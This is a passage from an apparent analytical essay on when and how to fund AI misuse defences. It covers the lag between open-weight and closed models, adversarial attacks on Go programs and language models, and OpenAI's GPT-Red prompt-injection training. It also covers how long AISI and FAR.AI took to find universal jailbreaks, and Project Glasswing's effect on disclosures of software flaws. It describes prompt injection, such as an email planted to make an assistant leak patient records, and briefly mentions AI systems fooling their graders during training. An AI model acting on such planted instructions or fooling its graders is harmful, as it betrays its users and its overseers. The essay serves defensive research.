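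Finishing a defence in month 24 instead of month 30 can change the outcome only if the transition comes between those months. It doesn't help if the transition comes in month 20, before the defence is ready on either schedule, or in month 36, when it would have been ready anyway. If the transition is equally likely to come at any time between month 12 and month 48, the chance that it falls within the six months gained is one in six. If the defence would cut the risk of disaster at the transition from 20% to 5%, finishing it six months earlier lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points.

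Delaying a dangerous transition gives people more time to prepare, but it can also prolong other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that this is true of superintelligence because it might reduce most other risks, including those from synthetic biology. Delaying superintelligence therefore tends to lower the total risk only if its danger is large compared with all the other risks combined. Faster defensive work mostly avoids this trade-off. For instance, screening DNA orders sooner reduces the risk from synthetic biology without prolonging other dangers.

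### How much warning defenders get

Whether a defence is ready in time depends partly on when defenders learn they need it. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should make the most of the adaptation buffer instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading. Her argument rests on the difference between two policy targets. A frontier target concerns whichever AI models are the most advanced at the time. Training them takes enormous computing clusters, so governments can track the few organisations that have one. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The cost of matching that ability soon falls, as it did with GPT-3, and Toner says a high-end gaming chip is often enough within a couple of years.

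She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can identify dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by running trials measuring how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

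Suppose a private model first manages the attack in month 6, an open-weight model matches it in month 12, and defenders who start in month 6 need 24 months. Holding back the open-weight model until month 18 shortens the hospitals' exposure by six months, and so does predicting the capability in month 0 and starting the defence then. But the two can prevent different amounts of harm. If attacks grow by 10% a month because AI is improving generally, criminals who start in month 18 start at the level attacks would have reached by then anyway. The delay therefore removes only the mildest six months and prevents about 17% of the harm, while the earlier start removes the worst six and prevents about 53%.

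The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long the buffer is now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the best current open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days, and 177 days for the best American open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, using a different index.

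For hacking, the lag seems somewhat longer. AISI gave AI models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

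In July, AISI couldn't tell whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, had made in April. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly had, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, though they warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

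The actual buffer may be longer than these figures, because companies test their models privately before releasing them and can warn defenders. It may also be shorter, because criminals can trick a closed model into helping them or steal its weights. Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in. A critic quoted in the article replies that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

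Four to seven months may be enough to repair a known flaw if hospitals install the fix promptly, but it is far too short for a defence that takes two years to build. For slow defences, forecasting looks more promising than holding models back for a few extra months, because it lets defenders start before anyone has demonstrated the attack.

Toner herself doubts that the buffer will be enough if AI advances very fast. If several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and international turmoil all arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique could also suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

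### Robust AI models before, after or never

Timing also matters for the robustness of AI models. Researchers could count the problem as solved once nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remain. They might solve it before transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), after it, or never.

If researchers would solve the problem many years before transformative AI anyway, faster work reduces harm only in the meantime. If they would solve it just in time, faster work adds a margin of safety, though perhaps not an essential one, because people could still check much of what weaker AI systems did and catch many of their mistakes.

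If the solution would come only after transformative AI, the most powerful systems yet would be easy to trick when mistakes would do the most harm. Developers could protect such a system from outsiders by restricting who can use it or disconnecting it from the internet. Protecting the training process is harder. Developers use other AI models to grade a new system's answers and to look for signs of danger. If the graders are easy to fool, training may reward the new system for fooling them. Disconnecting the graders would not help, since they have to see the system's work to grade it.

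Faster work would matter most if it moved the solution from just after the arrival of transformative AI to just before. Moving it from three years after the arrival to two years after would shorten a dangerous period, but it couldn't reverse a disaster that had already happened. Companies would also have far more money and AI labour to put into the problem once transformative AI had arrived, so work done today might bring the solution forward by very little.

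If no full solution exists, working on one earlier cannot make it arrive sooner. Partial protections could still make attacks harder, but most of the lasting value would come from limiting what a tricked model can do. A hospital could give each AI system access only to the records it needs, use several checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way, and keep copies of its data offline. Countries might also deter each other from attacking their AI systems, but deterrence works badly when a victim cannot tell who attacked.

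Robustness research has so far made attacks harder without stopping them, so counting on a full solution in time would be unwise. Work on limiting the damage from tricked models seems the safer choice, since it helps even if that solution comes late or never.

### The argument for waiting

Even if a defence would make a lasting difference, it may be better to start later, when the same work takes much less time. Suppose a defence needs 24 months of work by human researchers, and AI systems that can do this work six times as fast will be available in a year. A team that starts now does half the work in the first year, and AI finishes the rest in two months, so the defence is ready after 14 months. A team that waits for the AI systems needs four months once they arrive and finishes after 16, so the year of human work brings the defence forward by only two months.

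The philosopher Toby Ord gave an older reason for waiting in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks. People see distant dangers poorly, so they may prepare for the wrong one, choose the wrong approach or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought work that sets the direction of later efforts, builds lasting skills or brings in more people could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also saw some reason to start early on research with many steps that must be done in order.

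When Ord wrote, experts in a survey he cited expected human-level AI in roughly 25 to 35 years. If the danger is much closer than that, people can see it more clearly, which weakens his main reason for waiting. A shorter timeline would also leave less time for projects that require many successive steps.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people should pay extra attention to dangers that might come early, even if they are unlikely to. Fewer people will have worked on an early danger by the time it arrives, so each extra person makes more difference. He compares preparing for a world in which human-level AI arrives "soon", within 20 years, with preparing for one in which it arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years. The value of an extra unit of work for the first world, relative to the second, is

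(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each world, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work for the "soon" world about three times as valuable.

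His second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work later. It replaces the last two ratios with one that compares how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work for the "later" world is about 1.5 times as valuable as work for the "soon" world. Cotton-Barratt thought the right answer was between the two models. Individual estimates varied widely, and those for r_later / r_soon ranged from 1.4 to 30.

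The probabilities have changed since 2015. If both worlds were now equally likely and the other medians still held, work for the "soon" world would come out ahead by 15 to 1 under the first model and 3 to 1 under the second. Some forecasters would put the odds of the "soon" world much higher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They take this to imply that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

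These forecasts change quickly. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found the opposite error in an earlier scenario, with measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their November update in a hurry and say it may contain modelling errors.

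If they are roughly right, cheap research labour is close, which strengthens the argument for waiting. But the same labour could help attackers, and the most dangerous transition might come before defenders have made much use of it. Lifland and colleagues also think AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably share human aims, so defenders might not be able to trust the defences it designs. For now, AI cannot do all of this kind of research. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, none reliably met its standards, and the models fell short on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments.

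Waiting also makes much less sense when a defence takes a long time to build or organise. Toner's examples of useful preparation include stockpiles of protective equipment and infrastructure for quickly expanding vaccine production. Suppose a vaccine plant takes 18 months to build, however quickly AI designs the vaccine. Starting a year earlier brings the plant forward by a year, compared with two months for the research project. Retraining hospital staff and negotiating rules for DNA suppliers may be similarly hard to speed up.

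AI systems that can do research may be a year away, so defenders have the most to gain from starting now on slow physical and organisational work, and on protections that must be ready when those systems arrive. There is much less reason to fund a three-year software project now if it would be useful only after that.

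## Experiments on making AI models harder to fool or misuse

The tractability premise is that extra effort produces working defences sooner. Research on fooling AI models is the longest-running test of this premise, because people have been attacking and repairing these models for more than a decade.

In 2013, papers by Biggio and colleagues and by Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a machine-learning model misread it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In a standard version of the problem, the attacker may change each pixel of a picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker calculates which way to change each pixel, although the changes look like noise. A person barely notices them, but a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, may label a tumour as healthy tissue.

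The most common defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, add the inputs that fooled it to its training data with the correct answers, train it further and repeat. However, the model may learn to resist the attacks it has seen but not new ones.

### Image classifiers

Many early defences did badly when other researchers retested them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) collects several examples. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from one 2018 conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a standard set of attacks on more than 50 defended classifiers. All but one did worse than their developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Developers had often tested their defences only against attacks not tuned to them.

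Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. A model could improve on average and still do worse than random guessing when the testers chose the attack it handled worst. Talluri finds steady progress on the standard benchmarks, but those measure protection against a specified attack, and real attackers can choose another.

### The Go experiments

The board game Go is a good test of whether models become hard to fool once they are good enough at their task, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

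Their first attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won almost every game, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers fixed that weakness with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, using less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It wins by luring KataGo into blunders around large rings of stones, but it loses to human amateurs, and even a novice can learn to avoid those blunders.

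Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to repair the problem. They expected Go to be unusually favourable for defence, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and the weakness was easy to describe. They tested three approaches:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, with 8% of the compute spent on the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
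- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the design was to blame.

None of the three withstood newly trained attackers, although the attackers' success depended heavily on how far ahead the program searched.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
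|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before hardening | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, against the final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of hardening, one new attacker rarely won at a search setting where the original attacker had won almost every game against the unhardened program. But the attacker from the final round, trained with about a quarter of the defender's compute, won 42% of games even when the program searched much more deeply.

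Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any fixed attack took little compute. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. More money or better methods could speed up the search for new attacks, so their result doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that combines two designs, one better at local patterns and the other at the whole board. In 24 games from the original attacker, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but KataGo's developers had also stopped the original attacker, and their program was beaten after the attacker received only a modest amount of further training.

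### The case that effort has bought little

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to think that language models are harder to secure than earlier, narrower models such as image classifiers. They claim in the subtitle that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

Robustness problems are less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a picture, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. In the image problem, the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone attacking a language model may write anything. An attacker who has the model's weights can also alter the model.

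The problems are also harder to solve. With pictures, researchers can calculate the most damaging change and train against it. Text can't be adjusted as smoothly, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods. Developers therefore train mostly against attacks they already know.

Finally, progress is harder to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model may score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything also looks safe, even though it is useless. And companies update their models without announcing it, so two research teams may unknowingly test different systems.

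Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that slower progress is no surprise, because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, which might be simpler than classifying every picture correctly. They answer that people can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which makes it very hard to define what a model must never output or to check that it never does.

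The most important reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but they think worst-case security has "barely improved". Most attacks may fail more often while a determined expert still gets through.

So their subtitle overstates their argument. Average-case progress can prevent a great deal of fraud, because a criminal who wants a thousand phishing emails needs the model to comply repeatedly. It helps much less against someone who needs a single set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen, though it still matters how much skill and time it takes to get them.

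### How to read a robustness curve

To see whether attackers or defenders are gaining, researchers vary the resources on both sides, because a single test shows only which side won that time. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with language models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as recognising spam.

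Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, attackers' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, and to below 5% after further rounds. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

Howe and colleagues then plotted, on logarithmic axes, the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute also doubles what the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute.

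Extra spending on defence can still stop some attackers when the slope is below 1. If the slope is 0.8 and the defender spends 1,024 times as much, the attack becomes 256 times as expensive. An attacker whose budget has also grown 1,024-fold can easily afford that, but one whose budget has grown less than 256-fold cannot.

With the same compute used for defense, larger models also took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, defenders could eventually gain the advantage by making models larger and training them adversarially, but this extrapolates from small models and a few kinds of attack. Adversarial training protected larger models better than small ones against a slightly altered attack, but it did not reliably protect models of any size against a very different one.

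Robustness also has to keep up with capability, since a more capable model can do more damage when somebody tricks it. The table shows how the damage per dollar of a criminal's effort changes if the damage they could do with a hospital's AI assistant doubles every year.

| Cost of tricking the assistant | Damage per dollar after four years |
|---|---|
| Grows 50% a year | 3.2 times the starting level |
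| Doubles every year | Unchanged |
| Triples every year | 0.2 times the starting level |

In the top row, tricking the assistant costs five times as much as it did at the start, and a report on its robustness would show progress every year. But attacks have become more worthwhile, because capability has improved faster than robustness. The gap will close only if robustness improves faster than capability.

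More capable models are not reliably more robust. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to companies' effort, which is good evidence that work on robustness can succeed.

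The more recent *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about model size. It measured the compute needed to get past the refusals of ten models. Within one family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed by 20 for a compute-heavy type of attack, but by only 2.8 for a lighter type. The lighter attack still worked on 94% of harmful requests within ten attempts, compared with 99% for the smallest model. Part of the increase comes from larger models taking more compute to run, and the company, rather than the attacker, may pay for that compute.

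Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that training can undo earlier gains. In one model, the cheap attack succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, and on 90% after two more stages of training. In another model, dedicated safety training made two types of attack less successful but raised the success rate of a third from 36% to 67%, so a developer who tested only the first two would have reported an improvement.

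### Training against a stronger attacker

The Go experiments suggested that defenders had too few good attacks to train on. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attempt by OpenAI to fix this. The team worked mainly on prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material an AI assistant reads. For example, an email to a hospital might contain text meant to make the assistant send patient records to a stranger.

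OpenAI trained one model, GPT-Red, to attack and several others to resist while still completing their tasks, so that each side had to keep improving. It used roughly as much compute for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

In scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers had. Rando and colleagues' claim that human experts outdo automated search therefore no longer holds everywhere. But Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

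The defence improved as well. In an exercise that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest. On the hardest held-out sets of attacks and tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

The human attacks were a fixed set, and in Go, fixed attacks were the easier kind to defend against. The 4% figure is more impressive because GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to the model it was attacking. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. To match the test that the hardened Go programs failed, researchers would have to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself. Wallace and colleagues hope to continue the cycle with stronger models on both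 sides, and they describe robustness as "far from solved".

Still, this is the clearest case so far of a large, deliberate effort producing a more robust model. Such efforts have become expensive, and few universities or charities could pay for a training run of that size.

### How long deployed safeguards hold

Companies add further layers of protection to the models they offer the public, such as separate systems that screen for dangerous requests. AISI tests these layers by trying to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

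AISI's expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get past those of a model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. However, the 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public, and two models are too few to establish a rate of progress. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

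The gains are also narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' dedicated investment in blocking a small set of requests. This supports the idea that investment can make models harder to misuse, but it also means that one can infer little about a model's safeguards against fraud from the time it takes to jailbreak it for biological misuse.

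Companies differ just as much. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but universal jailbreaks for two other leading models cost less than $300 to find. Every weakness it found was of a known type for which defences already existed.

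Experts can do better than FAR.AI's tools. According to Penligent, a security firm citing OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000. FAR.AI describes its ranking as a floor and doesn't certify any model as secure.

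The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of a jailbreak related to hacking. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic had dealt with the problem by the end of the month, when the government lifted the restrictions. Because the model runs on Anthropic's own servers, the company could repair the safeguards for every user at once.

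In hacking, it is less clear that safeguards are becoming more durable. AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, The Decoder reported, and could not verify how well OpenAI's later fixes worked. Defeating GPT-5.6's safeguards also sometimes took AISI only hours. Meanwhile, models have become much better at hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, solved a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

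OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. The higher refusal rate therefore helps most if OpenAI also notices repeated attempts and blocks the account. A refusal rate on the company's own tests is also no substitute for measuring how long an outside expert would need to get past the safeguards.

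### Failures without an attacker

Robustness also covers unusual conditions that nobody created on purpose. Waymo's driverless cars are a useful case because the company records harm directly. In its published comparisons, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

Suppose several of the cars nevertheless drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the company has to stop driverless freeway rides until it fixes the software.

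Such a failure would be consistent with the good crash figures, which are averages over an enormous number of mostly ordinary miles, while the imagined closure is a rare situation that the software misreads. Cars that share software can also make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely with a thousand human drivers who learned separately.

Average performance is a better guide when nobody is attacking a system than it is for jailbreaks. Road crews do not place cones to exploit weaknesses in Waymo's software, but an attacker would look for such weaknesses and could turn a failure that happens once in a million miles into one that happens every time. Without attackers, engineers can reduce harm substantially by fixing common failures first, and they do not have to worry about attackers adapting, which is the subject of the response premise. Rare failures still matter when a single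 one could be catastrophic.

### What would count against more funding

Waymo can count injuries per mile, but a jailbreak test usually measures how often a model answered a forbidden request, which is only loosely related to harm. AISI points out that the answer may be inaccurate, or that a novice may be unable to use it.

Tests of a single model also don't measure what attackers do after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year successfully misuse one popular model, and better safeguards then stop 900 of them. If 800 of those 900 succeed with a weaker model instead, the popular model's benchmark shows a 90% improvement, but the number of crimes falls by only 10%. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends greatly on the weakest capable model that attackers can reach. AISI thinks strong safeguards on leading models are still worth having because they lengthen the adaptation buffer.

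Measuring the effect on harm would require data more like Waymo's records. Researchers could count confirmed cases of fraud or intrusion in which criminals used AI, identify the models involved, and check whether the total falls after one company improves its safeguards or whether criminals switch to other companies' models.

Funders should also ask what companies would do without their money. Prompt injections hurt the customers who pay for AI assistants, so companies have a strong reason to prevent them, and OpenAI's spending on GPT-Red is consistent with this. Biological misuse mostly threatens people who are not customers, so companies have less commercial reason to prevent it. The wide differences between companies suggest that some have not adopted protections their competitors already use. Extra money would probably do more good if it went toward spreading those protections, testing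 models independently and finding safeguards that still work in open-weight models. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though it is unclear how well this works in practice.

Some results would be good reasons to stop increasing funding. One would be if newly trained attackers kept beating each generation of models as easily as the last, even though defenders were spending much more. Another would be if total misuse stayed the same when safeguards improved, because attackers simply switched models. It would also count against the work if companies that made no special effort reached the same robustness a few months later, though the poor correlation between capability and robustness is evidence against this.

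The simplest warning sign for a particular danger would be that models become more capable in that field but their safeguards take experts no more time to defeat. Biological safeguards haven't shown this sign so far. Hacking safeguards may have, since AISI took six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's and sometimes only hours to defeat its successor's. An independent measurement of how long GPT-6 Astra's safeguards take to defeat would help show whether OpenAI's latest work has changed this.

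## What happened when defenders got a stronger AI model first

Safeguards that hold for a few months help mainly if defenders use those months well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave some defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. It let selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to repair their own software, rather than selling the model to everyone. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

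Project Glasswing is the most direct test so far of whether earlier defence reduces harm. Some of the world's largest software makers had the model for months while other firms could not get it, and researchers can count software flaws using public records.

### Who had access and who did not

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The partners could use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not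 name. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June.

Firms under Chinese or Russian control could not join at any stage. Anthropic does not sell its services in either country, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to companies with majority owners there, wherever they operate. Independent researchers who look for flaws in exchange for rewards did not get the model either.

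The ban on Chinese firms makes a comparison possible because it came seven months before the programme and was unrelated to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic chose very large companies with strong security teams as partners, so comparing the two groups at a single moment would reveal little. Comparing how each group changed after April is more informative.

### How much stronger the model was

Mythos Preview was clearly better than other models at carrying out attacks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI could not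 say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw it already has information about. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

Defenders mostly need the other skill, finding flaws, and the evidence on that is mixed. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But only one of the five Mythos Preview reports received by the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models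 were already very good at finding flaws and that the main improvements may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

The partners also received free computing and had a strong reason to search harder than usual, so any effect of Glasswing can't be attributed to the model alone. The combined effect is still useful to know when deciding whether to fund a similar programme.

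### How Mosk compared the firms

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, collected all 176,384 flaws added to the software industry's public register between January 2024 and October 2026, and 720 more listed only in China's national database. For each flaw, Mosk identified the firm whose product it affects and, where possible, who found it. For flaws that attackers were reported to be using, Mosk took the date of the first report from two catalogues of known attacks, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

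The main comparison covers 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, over the six months before the April launch and the six months after it. Suppose a Glasswing firm disclosed 30 flaws a month before the launch and 72 afterwards, while a Chinese firm went from 5 to 6. Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.4 at the Glasswing firm and 1.2 at the Chinese firm. If the Glasswing firm's disclosures would also have grown by a factor of 1.2 without access to the model, then access doubled them, because 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.

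Mosk estimates this for all the firms at once with the equation

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

Here N is the number of flaws in a firm's products made public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than Xiaomi, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosures at all firms. Access is 1 once a firm officially has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.784, so access multiplied 1 + N by e^0.784, or about 2.2. A typical Glasswing firm had 29 disclosures a month before the launch, so the estimate implies about 65 a month afterwards.

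The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their growth before the partners got early access in March. Mosk also found no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier, and the original result held when any one of the Glasswing firms was left out.

China's disclosure rules could also have skewed the comparison. Vendors there must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If the authorities had responded to Glasswing by keeping more flaws secret, the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead merely because fewer Chinese flaws were published. But Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, up from 46 a month to 62, and the share that outsiders published without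 needing the vendor's cooperation hardly changed. Mosk acknowledges that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities withheld completely.

Another comparison makes the size of the effect less certain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. The comparison could only run until May, before the June expansion, so it leaves out the months when disclosures rose most. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the unnamed organisations with access, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

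The other check accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and Chinese firms also could not use. Adding a separate step for that release lowers the estimated effect of Mythos Preview from about 120% to about 63%. The February step also covers March, when the partners were already trying Mythos Preview, so the data cannot cleanly separate the two models' effects, and the size of Mythos Preview's effect is much less certain than its direction.

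### More flaws found, including serious ones

The extra disclosures were not mainly trivial. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow above-median damage, rose by a factor of 2.5. Disclosures of flaws that someone can exploit over the internet without a password roughly doubled, as did those of subtle flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file. The increase in subtle flaws suggests that the firms did more than collect the errors that AI finds most easily.

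Most of the additional flaws seem to be new discoveries rather than a backlog of old reports that the firms released. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and disclosures that had waited more than three months did not increase.

It is less clear how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. This eightfold rise is the best evidence that access to the model mattered. Outsiders' reports about the same firms also rose, from 18 to 54 a month, although independent researchers did not have the model. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but public AI models and a general rush to look for flaws probably also explain part of the increase. In the remaining cases, the finder is unknown.

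Epoch AI (2026) separately counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations, a group that overlaps with the Glasswing firms. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI warns that greater interest in finding flaws may have caused part of the rise.

### Whether vendors kept up

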